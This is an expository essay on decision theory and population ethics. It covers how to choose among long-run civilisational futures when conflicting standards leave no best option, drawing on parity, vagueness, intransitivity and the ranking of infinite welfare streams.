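# Choosing among long-run futures when no criterion selects one

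## Long-run futures and what it means that nothing selects one

Some decisions affect the course of a civilisation, or of a technology, for thousands of years or far longer. Examples might include settling other planets, altering the human genome, or adopting a constitution that nobody can later amend. Philosophers and economists who study these decisions usually judge futures by a standard, such as welfare or the control that people have over their own lives, and prefer whichever future does best by it. This method works less well when people accept several standards that favour different futures. After they rule out every future that is plainly worse than another, several may remain, and nothing they accept shows that any one of them is best.

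### Two ways to describe a trajectory

A trajectory is the course that a civilisation or technology takes over a very long time, including the states it passes through. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) considers the whole period in which human civilisation could last. It counts as human any civilisation that traces back to the present population, even if its members are another species or machines. It distinguishes four types of trajectory.

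In a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays recognisable to a present-day observer. Baum and colleagues doubt that this can last. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable within a few hundred million to a few billion years, and they expect a catastrophe or a technical upheaval to end the status quo well before then. A catastrophe trajectory may mean extinction, or it may leave survivors who have to rebuild. Industry arose independently only once, in Britain, perhaps through a run of coincidences, and the most accessible fossil fuels are now gone. Baum and colleagues tentatively judge that survivors who lost industry would be about as likely to recover it as not. A technological transformation trajectory follows a breakthrough, for instance in biotechnology or artificial intelligence, that puts civilisation on a fundamentally different course, for better or worse. In an astronomical trajectory,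 civilisation spreads beyond the Earth, perhaps to some of the billions of planets it could settle in the galaxy.

The types of trajectory overlap. A new technology may cause a catastrophe or make space settlement possible, and the descendants of a catastrophe's survivors may still reach other stars. A trajectory's type also doesn't determine how good it is. Baum and colleagues leave the vertical axis of their graphs unlabelled because what to plot depends partly on ethics. Someone who values the total quality of life across the population will want to track population size, which matters much less to someone who values the average. Someone concerned with the worst off will look at inequality, and someone who gives most weight to suffering could count population growth as a loss. The same expansion into space may therefore appear as a rise on one graph and a fall on another.

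Even the astronomical trajectories probably end, since the stars will stop shining in about 10¹⁴ years. The end of civilisation would then be a common state, which is a condition that trajectories with different starting points all approach, whether or not it is good. A single ideal is one conception of the best future, towards which people think civilisation develops or should be steered. There may be no trajectory that reaches it.

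A second way of describing trajectories puts value itself on the vertical axis. Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, writes v(t) for the value of humanity at time t and τ for the time at which humanity ends. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt = v̄τ

The integral runs from the present, t = 0, to τ, and v̄ is the average height of the curve. A future that averages 100 units of value a year for a million years has the same area under its curve as one that averages 1 unit a year for 100 million years, so the two are equally good on this measure, however different they would be to live in.

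A theory of value determines what the height of the curve represents. For a classical utilitarian, it is the happiness minus the suffering at that moment; other theories may add knowledge, art or the natural environment. Ord mainly requires that value be at least roughly a quantity, so that it makes sense to add it up, and that each portion of it belong to a particular time. Many theories meet both conditions, but the view that the best future has the highest average wellbeing among everyone who will ever live does not, because the contribution of one century then depends on who lives in all the others. Ord gives later value the same weight as earlier value and considers only futures of finite length. He also warns that the framework does not cover any part of morality that is unrelated to value, such as personal freedoms and unbreakable rules.

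Nobody can draw the curve without settling on a theory of value. A person who accepts two standards and has no way to weigh them against each other will have two curves, and so two areas, for every future. They can use Ord's arithmetic to compare futures within each standard, but not to combine the two areas into one.

### Choosing without a best option

Theories of rational choice have mostly required people to choose the best option, usually defined as one that is at least as good as every other available option. In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Isaac Levi (1986) denied that a person always has a single ranking of his or her values. He argued that people often have to choose before they have balanced those values, and that a rational act then only has to be "admissible", not optimal. An option is admissible if the standards and rules the decision-maker accepts do not rule it out, even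 if they do not show it to be best.

Levi illustrates the gap in such rankings with a man who has an obligation to repay money. The obligation ranks repaying by cheque above not repaying, but it doesn't rank cheque and cash against each other. This is different from ranking them equal, and some other concern, such as convenience, may rank them later.

Levi (1999) points out in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* that choosing an admissible option does not commit the chooser to judging it optimal. A government that steers towards one admissible future therefore need not claim that the others were worse.

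Levi meant the test to apply only to options that the decision-maker recognises as available. This restriction matters for long-run futures because nobody chooses a whole future. A parliament chooses a law, or a company chooses an investment, that makes some futures more likely than others, and "choosing a future" is shorthand for that kind of choice.

Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, questions whether a choice without a best option can be justified so easily. The paper separates two ways in which a best option can be missing. If the ranking runs in a circle, with *a* better than *b*, *b* better than *c* and *c* better than *a*, Jitendranath thinks it reasonable to pick any of the three. If the ranking has gaps, Jitendranath argues that an option's being no worse than any other does not by itself justify choosing it. Jitendranath directs this argument at a rule of the economist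 Amartya Sen's and does not assess Levi's. But it is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on admissibility, because showing that an option has survived the tests does not yet give a reason for choosing it.

### Four futures and two standards

Suppose a decision-maker can choose among four futures and accepts two standards, welfare and people's control over their own lives, each scored out of ten.

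| Future | Welfare | Control over one's own life |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 4 |

In A, people live extremely well under arrangements they have little power to change. In B, they run their own lives but are badly off. C is middling in both respects, and D is slightly worse than C in both, so anyone who can choose C can reject D.

A and B are harder to rank because nothing in the example fixes the relative weights of welfare and control. If *w* is the weight on welfare and 1 − *w* the weight on control, A's combined score is 2 + 8*w* and B's is 10 − 8*w*. A therefore scores higher if *w* is above one half, and B scores higher if it is below.

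The common scale is only an illustrative assumption. The sums above would mean nothing without a unit in which one point of welfare equals one point of control, and nobody has such a unit. Things can still be ranked without one, as the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) observes in an article also called *Hard Choices*: a lifetime achievement contributes more to a person's wellbeing than an apple pie does, though no unit measures both. Likewise, rejecting D requires only the judgement that C is better by each standard, not an exchange rate between the standards. The table also simplifies by treating control as something to score and trade. Someone who thinks that people have a right to run their own lives, which no amount of welfare can outweigh, would rule A out instead of giving it two points out of ten.

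### Why nothing selects a future

A and B may both remain candidates for any of four reasons: the decision-maker does not know the facts, does not know the right standard, has to decide with people who disagree, or faces two futures for which no correct ranking exists. Several of these reasons usually hold at once in practice, but separating them is still useful because what helps with one can be useless for another.

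Two people who share every standard could still disagree about a policy because they don't know all the facts. In reality, the scores in the table would be forecasts, and bad ones. In an example from Ord, a single unknown fact determines whether a policy is good or bad. The policy brings forward all of humanity's progress by a short time δt. If something external, such as the Sun, fixes the date at which humanity ends, the policy is worth about (v_τ − v₀)δt, where v₀ is the value of humanity now and v_τ is its value at the end. This is a gain if the value is higher at the end than now. If progress itself leads to the end, say through a dangerous invention, the end comes sooner too, and the policy is worth about −v₀δt, which is a loss if present value is positive.

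The remedy is to find out more or, failing that, to assign probabilities to the possibilities and compare the expected results of each action. Full knowledge is too much to ask, so Chang proposes practical certainty, which means having enough confidence given what is at stake. Someone who is fairly sure they switched off the kitchen lights can go on to work, but the same confidence would not be enough if the question were whether a baby was still in a closed car. This standard is hard to meet for long-run decisions because the stakes are enormous and the evidence is thin.

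We could do any amount of such research and still not know which standard is right. Suppose the scores are certain and there is a correct weight on welfare, but nobody knows what it is. The natural response is moral argument, and if that doesn't settle the question, the decision-maker can hedge by averaging the possible weights. If the correct weight is either 0.8 or 0.3, and each seems equally likely, the average is 0.55, which gives A a score of 6.4 and B a score of 5.6. Averaging is open to dispute because it assumes that the rival standards share a scale, but anyone who accepts it can reach a definite answer without knowing the correct weight.

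In *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, Levi (1982) distinguishes doubt about what is true from having no single answer. In his example, Miss Julie wavers between a probability of 0.9 and one of 0.1 that the first player will win a tennis match. If she believes that exactly one of these figures is true, and gives 0.9 a probability *x* of being the true one, she ought to act on the single probability 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*). Levi thinks a rational person can also be in a position where both figures are permissible to use and neither is true or false. It then makes no sense to call one more probable than the other, so there is no average to take. Miss Julie may later drop one of the figures without risking error.

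People can disagree without either kind of ignorance. Suppose one group is sure that the weight on welfare is 0.8 and another is sure that it is 0.3. The first scores A at 8.4, C at 5 and B at 3.6; the second scores B at 7.6, C at 5 and A at 4.4. Each group has a complete ranking and a clear favourite. If one group is mistaken, argument may persuade it. If neither gives way, they need a procedure that both can accept, such as a vote or a bargain. A bargain may well settle on C, which both groups rank second. A single person who is unsure which weight is correct has no comparable reason to settle on C, because there is no opponent to satisfy.

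The last possibility is that there is no ranking of A and B to discover. The facts are known, no weight is uniquely correct, and there may be only one decision-maker. Levi distinguishes a person who recognises several probabilities as permissible, and may know her own mind perfectly well, from one who is committed to a definite probability but cannot identify it. In the example, several weights are likewise permissible, so further study would not single out one of them. The decision-maker can adopt an additional rule, commit to one of the admissible futures without claiming that it ranked higher, or look for a way to postpone the choice.

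Philosophers disagree about whether this ever happens. Ignorance is perhaps the most widely accepted explanation of hard choices, and its defenders can always reply that a ranking exists but nobody has found it. Chang answers with cases in which the chooser is the authority on how the options compare. Asked to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year, a person may judge that neither is less painful overall and that they are not equally painful either, and it is hard to see what information that person lacks. Chang's explanation is that the options are on a par, a relation distinct from both equality and incomparability. She extrapolates from such cases to choices between careers, where nobody has the same authority. Extrapolating to whole civilisations is a bigger step, and ignorance is much harder to rule out there, since most of the people who would live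 in A or B do not yet exist and cannot be asked.

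## Why two good futures may have no ranking

There is a short argument that many pairs of futures are not equally good, even though neither future seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a decision-maker could toss a coin between them and lose nothing.

### The small-improvement argument

Take futures A (10 for welfare, 2 for control) and B (2, 10) again. Suppose someone has thought about both at length and judges neither to be better. Now add one point of welfare to A, letting the scale run a little past ten, and call the result A+ (11, 2).

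1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A, because it has more welfare and just as much control.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, whatever is better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. A and B are therefore not equally good, and by step 1 neither is better.

Step 4 follows from what equality means. If two suitcases weigh exactly the same, dropping a coin into one makes it heavier. Hard choices are rarely like this. Step 3 is plausible because someone who could not rank A and B probably still could not rank them after a single point of welfare was added to one. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, call this the most influential argument of its kind and trace similar reasoning about preferences back to the 1950s.

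The argument shows at most how A and B are *not* related. Philosophers have offered four explanations of the pattern, with different consequences for what a decision-maker may do.

### Incomparability or parity

Joseph Raz took the pattern to be the mark of incomparability, meaning that no relation of value holds between A and B. His most distinctive argument concerns goods that people would lose by pricing them. Refusing to trade time with a spouse for money is part of the relationship, so someone willing to make the trade does not fully have the relationship that makes the time valuable. A people might regard self-government in the same way. Isaiah Berlin had earlier made a related claim, that some values conflict and have no common measure.

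Raz thinks a person can still choose rationally between incomparable options. Suppose a pear and a banana are incomparable. For Raz, wanting the pear is not a reason that counts in comparing them, but it can make choosing the pear rational. In *Hard Choices*, Chang objects that if the want bears on what to choose, it should already have been part of the comparison, so using it afterward counts it twice. If it doesn't bear on what to choose, bringing it in later creates a different choice. She concludes that people can only "plump" for one of two incomparable options, which means selecting it without guidance from reasons. Since people seem to reason their way through choices of career or home, she doubts that those options are incomparable. Raz could fairly answer that she assumes a rational choice always rests on a comparison, which he denies.

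Chang has another argument that doesn't depend on this assumption. If we lower the welfare in A one point at a time until it reaches (1, 2), B is better by both standards, so the two are comparable. We can then restore the points one by one. Chang holds that a small change along one dimension cannot make comparable options incomparable. If so, A must still be comparable with B when it is back at (10, 2). But by the small-improvement argument, A is neither better than B, nor worse, nor equal, so they must be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity.

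Chang explains parity by asking whether the difference in value between two options has any size and whether it favours one of them. If the options are equal, the difference has no size and favours neither. If one is better, the difference has size and favours that option. If they are on a par, the difference has size but favours neither. Chang thinks this happens when options are very different in quality but fall in roughly the same range of value, such as an original but undeveloped essay and a sound but derivative one that both earn a grade of B. Option A+ may be on a par with option B, and B with option A, even though A+ is better than A, so parity is not transitive.

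When two options are on a par, a person can choose either one for the reasons that favour it. They can also commit to some feature of one option, which Chang thinks gives them a new reason to choose it. This makes parity an attractive diagnosis for anyone who wants long-run choices to still be based on reasons.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument for parity relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Chang's step-by-step restoration of A has the same form, and steps that each look harmless may together cross a vague boundary. The objection removes the main reason for thinking that parity must exist, though parity could still be the best description of A and B.

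### Vagueness or ignorance

John Broome thinks vagueness fully explains why some options have no ranking. He set out this view in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997) and defended it again in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection. Some shades of orange are neither definitely redder than a given colour nor definitely not redder than it, and "better than" may have borderline cases too. A "sharpening" is a way of making a vague term exact, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening.

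In the example, each exact weight on welfare can serve as a sharpening. Suppose that every weight from 0.3 to 0.8 is acceptable. A scores higher than B above a weight of one half and lower below it, so it is indefinite which is better. A+ scores higher than B above 8/17, or about 0.47, so the extra point of welfare slightly narrows the range in which B scores higher but doesn't eliminate it. This explains why a small improvement doesn't settle a hard choice, using only the three familiar relations. It also means that steps 1 and 3 of the small-improvement argument are not definitely true, so its conclusion isn't either.

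Broome once argued from a more abstract principle. If it is definitely false that B is better than A, but not definitely false that A is better than B, then A seems to have the advantage and so ought to be definitely better. This principle would leave no room for options that are definitely unranked. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Elson, in which a traveller prefers large countries to others but doesn't care how large they are. It is definitely false that Ireland is a better destination than France. It is not definitely false that France is better, because France is a borderline large country. Yet France is not definitely better, because on some sharpenings of "large" neither country is large and the two are equally good. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* defends Broome's conclusion without the principle.

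Broome now gives more importance to what happens when choices come in sequence. Suppose a person chooses B over A+ on Monday and A over B on Tuesday. They end up with A, though they could have had A+. If these pairs are definitely unranked, neither choice was wrong, and it is hard to say what the person did wrong overall. On the vagueness view, Monday's choice was wrong at any weight above 0.47, and Tuesday's was wrong at any weight below 0.5. Every weight falls into at least one of these ranges, so the person definitely made a mistake, even if it is indefinite which choice it was. They may still make either choice on its own, since each option is best on some sharpening.

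Chang rejects this verdict. She thinks rational people may change direction in life and accept some loss as a result. Her stronger objection is that treating hard choices as cases of vagueness makes them too easy to settle. If a man is borderline bald, we can simply stipulate that he counts as bald, and nothing remains to dispute. But if someone stipulates that investment banking is a better career than interior design, the question of how the two careers compare remains open. The same seems true of A and B. If a government announced that 0.6 was the official weight on welfare, its citizens could still sensibly ask whether A was the better future.

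The two explanations may also be compatible. In *Incommensurability and vagueness*, Rabinowicz (2009) builds vagueness into a model of value that still allows several kinds of definitely unranked options. In his model, one option is better than another if people ought to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. It can be vague which preferences are permissible.

The remaining explanation is ignorance. Donald Regan argued that at least many of these cases have a ranking that people fail to see. Suppose the correct weight on welfare is exactly 0.49. Then A scores 5.92, B scores 6.08 and A+ scores 6.41. A+ is better than B, which is better than A, but no actual person could detect such small margins between such different ways of living. Steps 1 and 3 would then both be false, and the small-improvement argument would rest on confusing "does not seem better" with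 "is not better". This challenge is serious because nobody can directly observe the value of a civilisation.

The main objection is that the view requires exact truths that seem to have no source. It implies that for any two careers there is an exact salary at which one becomes better than the other, even if no one could ever learn what it is. Chang finds this hard to believe of careers, and it is even harder to believe of whole futures. If the view is right, further inquiry is always worth considering, because there is a better choice to find. On the other three diagnoses, inquiry can be complete without showing that either A or B is better.

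### Chains of apparent improvements

All four explanations still treat "better than" as transitive, meaning that an option which beats a second one also beats anything the second one beats. Larry Temkin's spectrum cases challenge this. In one, a very long life already contains fifteen mosquito bites a month, and one of a series of pains will be added to it. The mildest is one more bite a month for an immense time. Each later pain is slightly more intense than the one before but lasts only half as long, so most people would think it the lesser evil. The last is two years of excruciating torture, which hardly anyone thinks is better than the extra bites, however long they last.

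If the series had thirty lives, the first would contain more than a billion years of extra bites. Durations this long rarely matter in ordinary ethics, but they can in the study of long-run futures.

The cases threaten transitivity, the assumption that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z. Given transitivity, a chain of improvements can't end in something worse than its starting point. Temkin accepts that each step is an improvement and that the end is worse than the start, so he gives up transitivity. He argues that which considerations matter depends on which two options someone is comparing. For example, duration matters a great deal when comparing two similar pains, but hardly at all when comparing torture with a mosquito bite. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, replies that this dependence, on its most plausible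 readings, is necessary for intransitivity but not sufficient, so value could depend on the comparison and still be transitive.

Giving up transitivity also creates problems. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* (Handfield 2013) argues that giving it up very likely leads to scepticism about practical reason, and suggests treating some of the options as unranked instead. *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (Nebel 2018) constructs series that mix good and bad experiences. For these series, anyone who rejects transitivity has to say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which Nebel regards as impossible.

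The alternative is to deny that every step is an improvement. Henrik Andersson argues for this in his chapter of the collection, drawing on a theorem of Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Suppose "at least as good as" is transitive and ranks every pair, and some amount of torture is worse than any amount of mosquito bites. The theorem implies that the series contains two neighbouring pains such that some amount of the first is worse than any amount of the second, slightly milder one. At that point, halving the duration need not compensate for the greater intensity.

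A sharp break between two nearly identical pains is hard to accept, and Temkin insists that they are too alike for one. Andersson answers that the break need not have a definite location, just as no particular grain turns a collection of sand into a heap. Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, likewise argues that vagueness may often be the most natural diagnosis. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) make the related proposal that some steps in a series of populations lead to one that is only "almost better" than the one before, and that many such steps can add up to a loss.

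These replies look preferable to abandoning transitivity, since a person can doubt one step in a long series without giving up the practice of ranking. In *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, however, Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018) examine the options for saving transitivity and, as Andersson reports, find a difficulty. If a large enough increase in duration always restored a definite ranking, Temkin could rebuild his series with larger steps and the paradox would return. The paradox is blocked for good only if the ranking of some pair of pains stays indefinite however long the milder one lasts.

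### What happens to the single scale

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important things people can do. Its defenders often give each possible future a value, multiply it by the future's probability, and compare the totals. A recent argument against this method draws on both Chang and Temkin. If some futures are on a par, no single number represents how good each one is. Numbers also can't represent betterness if it is cyclic, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. It may then be rational to prefer a modest, certain benefit to a tiny chance of an enormous one, even if multiplying value by probability favors the latter.

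Intransitivity would be fatal to the method, because numerical order is transitive. Using several scales together does not help, because if X beats Y on every scale and Y beats Z on every scale, then X beats Z on every scale. But Temkin's conclusion that betterness is intransitive is also more doubtful than the claim that some futures are on a par. Parity is compatible with transitive betterness and does much less damage to the method. It replaces the single scale with a range of scales, one for each acceptable weighting. In Ord's terms, a future then has a different area under its curve for each weighting, and one future is still better than another if its area is greater on every weighting.

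Many of the judgements that matter most to longtermists still hold after this change. D is still worse than C. A future in which everyone dies soon, which scores zero for both welfare and control, is still worse than any of the four, though someone who also accepts a standard on which continued suffering outweighs everything good about survival may disagree. But longtermists can no longer claim to have calculated whether to aim for A or B. Larger stakes don't change this, because if A and B each last a billion times longer, every score rises in the same proportion and different weightings still give different rankings.

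Some reasoning about probabilities also still works, as a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare shows. Let B+ be B with one more point of control, or (2, 11). One policy leads to A if a coin lands heads and to B if it lands tails. Another leads to B+ on heads and A+ on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, the two outcomes are unranked. Yet the second policy's expected score is exactly half a point higher at every possible weight, because what A+ adds (*w*) and what B+ adds (1 − *w*) sum to one. Philosophers disagree about whether choosing the first policy would be irrational, but on the range-of-scales approach the second is clearly better, even though no single scale has been chosen.

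Parity is also a weaker reason to turn down long shots than it may seem. Suppose the choice is between saving ten million lives for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of saving a hundred trillion similar lives. The expected numbers of lives saved are ten million and a hundred million. Both options offer the same kind of good, so it isn't obvious why they should be on a par. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit would do better to object to maximising expected value, or to adding up benefits across people, and neither objection depends on Chang's account of parity.

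### When size restores a ranking

Longtermist arguments usually concern futures of very different sizes. Whether a large enough difference settles the comparison depends on what grows. If only the welfare in A increases, while its control stays at 2, A definitely beats B once its welfare exceeds 2 + 8(1 − *w*)/*w*, where *w* is now the lowest acceptable weight on welfare.

| Lowest acceptable weight on welfare | Welfare that A must exceed to be definitely better than B |
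|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | about 20.7 |
| 0.1 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 794 |
| 0 | no amount is enough |

As long as every acceptable view gives welfare some minimum weight, enough welfare will always outweigh control. If one acceptable view gives it no weight against control, A and B remain unranked however well people live in A. The same could happen if extra welfare mattered less and less, so that its total contribution stayed below some ceiling.

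A can become better than B by lasting longer. Suppose the scores are for one century and add up over time, as in Ord's framework. If A lasts more than five centuries and B lasts one, A has more total welfare and more total control, so it is better however the two are weighted. Length restores the ranking because it adds to both standards. It would not do so for someone who judges a civilisation by how free its members are at any given time, since lasting longer does not make them freer.

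Two futures may also have no ranking when their populations differ in size. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson wanted to avoid what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. They suppose that adding a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above a critical level, and they accept a range of critical levels. One population is better than another only if it is better at every level in the range, so two populations have no ranking if each is better at some levels.

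Suppose one future has a billion people at a welfare of 100 each, another has 200 billion people at a welfare of 1, and the critical level can be anywhere from 0 to 10. At a critical level of 0, the larger population is better, with a total of 200 billion against 100 billion. At 10, each of its members counts as −9, so it is worse, with a total of −1,800 billion against 90 billion. Adding more people with a welfare of 1 raises its total at a critical level of 0 and lowers it at 10, so the two populations will never be ranked, however large the second becomes.

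Arrhenius, in his chapter of the collection, calls this kind of incommensurability "greedy" and finds it implausible. He accepts that two populations may be unranked when one has more liberty and the other more welfare, as with A and B. But when populations differ only in welfare and numbers, he expects that the gains from adding people will at some point plainly outweigh the losses. Andersson points out, however, that Handfield and Rabinowicz themselves lack firm intuitions about whether a large enough difference on one dimension must outweigh the differences on others. A longtermist who treats numbers as decisive is relying on Arrhenius's expectation, so the dispute matters in practice. All these comparisons also assume that the totals are finite, which may be false if a future has no end.

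## Why futures without end resist a complete ranking

Adding up value can fail to rank futures even for someone who accepts a single standard and knows all the facts. Suppose one future gives every generation 1 unit of welfare, another gives every generation 2, and neither has a last generation. The second is plainly better, since every generation is better off, but both totals are infinite, so comparing them does not show this.

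Nobody knows whether the future is endless, but economists have a practical reason for treating it that way. A planner who looks only T years ahead must decide how much capital to leave in year T, in case the world continues. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), the planner can justify an amount only by assessing the world beyond T.

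### Ramsey's measure of shortfall

Frank Ramsey met this difficulty in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), when he asked how much of its income a nation should save. He imagined a community that lasts forever with a constant population, and gave later enjoyments the same weight as earlier ones. He assumed that saving could not raise the community's rate of enjoyment without limit, and used "Bliss" to mean the highest rate that saving could reach or approach. He then added up the amounts by which enjoyment fell short of Bliss, rather than enjoyment itself, and looked for the path with the smallest total.

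Ramsey treated time as continuous. With separate generations, as in HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise*, the total shortfall is

R = (B − u₁) + (B − u₂) + (B − u₃) + …

where u₁ is the welfare of the first generation, and so on. Suppose the shortfalls in one trajectory are 4, 2, 1 and so on, halving each time. In another they are 5, 1, 0.2 and so on, each a fifth of the one before.

R₁ = 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 4 / (1 − 1/2) = 8

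R₂ = 5 + 1 + 0.2 + … = 5 / (1 − 1/5) = 6.25

The second trajectory is better by 1.75 units, although its first generation makes the larger sacrifice.

Ramsey concluded from this that the rate of saving multiplied by the marginal utility of money should equal Bliss minus current utility. In his illustration, a family with £500 a year should save about £300. Spending the other £200 leaves the family 5 units of utility below Bliss, an extra pound is then worth about 1/60 of a unit, and 300 × 1/60 = 5. He admitted that this much saving was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

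Comparing trajectories by their total shortfall from Bliss works only if the shortfalls shrink fast enough. Shortfalls of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on tend to zero, but their total grows without limit. A trajectory that settles forever at 1 unit below Bliss and one that settles at 2 units below both have infinite totals, so the method cannot rank them, even though the first is better for everyone. Both trajectories must also be measured against the same Bliss level, and a decision-maker who cannot weigh welfare against control has no single level to use. Whether real societies approach any common state is a separate, historical question.

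### Overtaking and catching up

In 1965 the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker showed how to compare endless futures without finite totals, and David Gale used a similar test soon afterwards. The idea is to compare the running totals. If x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, … are the welfare levels of successive generations in two futures, x's lead after n generations is

Dₙ = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)

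- Catching-up: x is at least as good as y if there is some T such that Dₙ ≥ 0 for every n ≥ T. In words, from some generation onwards x's running total is never behind. If y does not also catch up with x, x is better.
- Overtaking: x is better than y if lim inf Dₙ > 0. In words, from some generation onwards x's lead never drops below some fixed positive amount.

Authors use different names for these tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, for instance, calls the first test "overtaking" and attributes it to von Weizsäcker.

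In the example of shortfalls, the second trajectory is 1 unit behind after one generation, level after two and 0.8 ahead after three. Its lead then grows towards 1.75, so it passes both tests. The tests can also rank the two futures that Ramsey's method could not, because a future that stays 1 unit below Bliss gains a unit in every generation on one that stays 2 units below.

Catching-up and overtaking can disagree. Compare (1, 0, 0, 0, …) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …). Each contains 1 unit of welfare in total, but the first stream's running total is always ahead, by 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8. Catching-up therefore ranks it higher, merely because its welfare arrives sooner. Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, describes the same verdict from a related criterion as a type of impatience. Overtaking leaves the pair unranked because the lead shrinks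 toward zero.

Neither test can rank the following pair.

| Generation | Welfare in x | Welfare in y | Running total in x | Running total in y | Dₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The pattern repeats forever, so the lead switches every generation and neither future catches up with the other. It doesn't follow that they are equally good. If x's first generation gains half a unit, x's lead, Dₙ, alternates between 1.5 and −0.5, and the pair remains unranked. This is the small-improvement argument again, without a conflict between standards. If the first generation gains a whole unit, Dₙ alternates between 2 and 0, and x catches up.

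Overtaking leaves many pairs of futures unranked. Suppose chance sets the welfare of every generation in both futures, independently and anywhere between 0 and 1. One future's lead in total welfare then almost certainly swings above and below zero forever, so overtaking fails to rank almost all pairs of this kind. Futures that depend on saving and investment are much less erratic, so this calculation probably exaggerates how often a planner would be unable to rank two futures.

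### Complete rankings that nobody can write down

A better test might rank every pair of futures. Economists have mostly looked for one that is complete in this sense, is transitive, and meets two further conditions. The strong Pareto condition requires one future to be better than another if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none. Finite anonymity requires that swapping the welfare levels of any two generations makes no difference to how good a future is. It follows that rearranging the levels of any finite number of generations makes no difference either.

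Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity and also be continuous. Roughly, continuity means that a verdict cannot flip when every generation's welfare changes by a vanishingly small amount. Some people will happily give up continuity, since any rule that puts one concern absolutely before another violates it. But Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without continuity, no numerical measure that gives better futures higher numbers can satisfy the other two conditions if welfare can take at least two levels.

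The proof needs only welfare levels of 0 and 1.

1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on. For any real number r between 0 and 1, let F(r) be the future in which generation n has welfare 1 if qₙ is less than r, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let F⁺(r) be F(r) with one generation raised from 0 to 1. By strong Pareto it has a higher number than F(r), so there is a gap between the two numbers.
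3. If s is larger than r, F(s) has infinitely many more fortunate generations than F(r). After at most one exchange between two generations, it is at least as good as F⁺(r) for everyone and better for some. Its number is therefore higher than that of F⁺(r).
4. The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap. Each gap contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as real numbers, and there are not.

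*On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) shows that no numerical measure preserves the overtaking criterion's rankings either.

One response is to weaken the Pareto condition. *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020) examines conditions between the weak and strong versions, and *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) continues this work. But a weaker condition can allow rankings that distinguish between very few futures. Weak Pareto requires a future to be better only when every generation gains. If each generation's welfare can only be 0 or 1, Zame (2007) observes in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, a ranking can satisfy weak Pareto by placing the future in which everyone has 1 at the top and treating all the others as equally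 good. That ranking is complete, but it ranks a future in which only one generation has 0 no higher than one in which every generation does.

Another response is to drop the requirement that a ranking assign each future a number. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete and transitive rankings satisfying strong Pareto and finite anonymity exist. He began with the comparisons that the two conditions force. One future is better than another if we can rearrange finitely many of its generations so that it is worse for nobody and better for somebody. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a general theorem about orderings guarantees that some complete ranking agrees with all the forced comparisons.

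The theorem allows too many complete rankings to be of practical help. Neither x nor y in the table can be rearranged in finitely many steps to be at least as good as the other for everyone. Some of the complete rankings therefore rank x above y and others rank y above x, and Svensson's conditions give no reason to prefer one ranking to another.

The theorem does not show how to construct such a ranking, because it relies on the Axiom of Choice, a principle of set theory that allows a selection from each of infinitely many sets without any rule for making it. Zame proves that, when welfare levels can take any value from 0 to 1, the usual axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that a complete and transitive ranking exists, even if it has to satisfy only finite anonymity and weak Pareto. Adding a weaker choice principle that suffices for almost all of economics does not change this. With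 the full Axiom of Choice such rankings do exist, but even then nobody can prove that a particular ranking defined by a formula meets the conditions.

Lauwers reaches a similar result when welfare can only be 0 or 1. His Pareto condition, which lies between the weak and strong versions, counts a change as an improvement if infinitely many generations gain and none loses. Any transitive ranking that satisfies both this condition and finite anonymity either is incomplete or has no explicit description. A complete ranking can be proved to exist, but Lauwers says nobody will ever find one.

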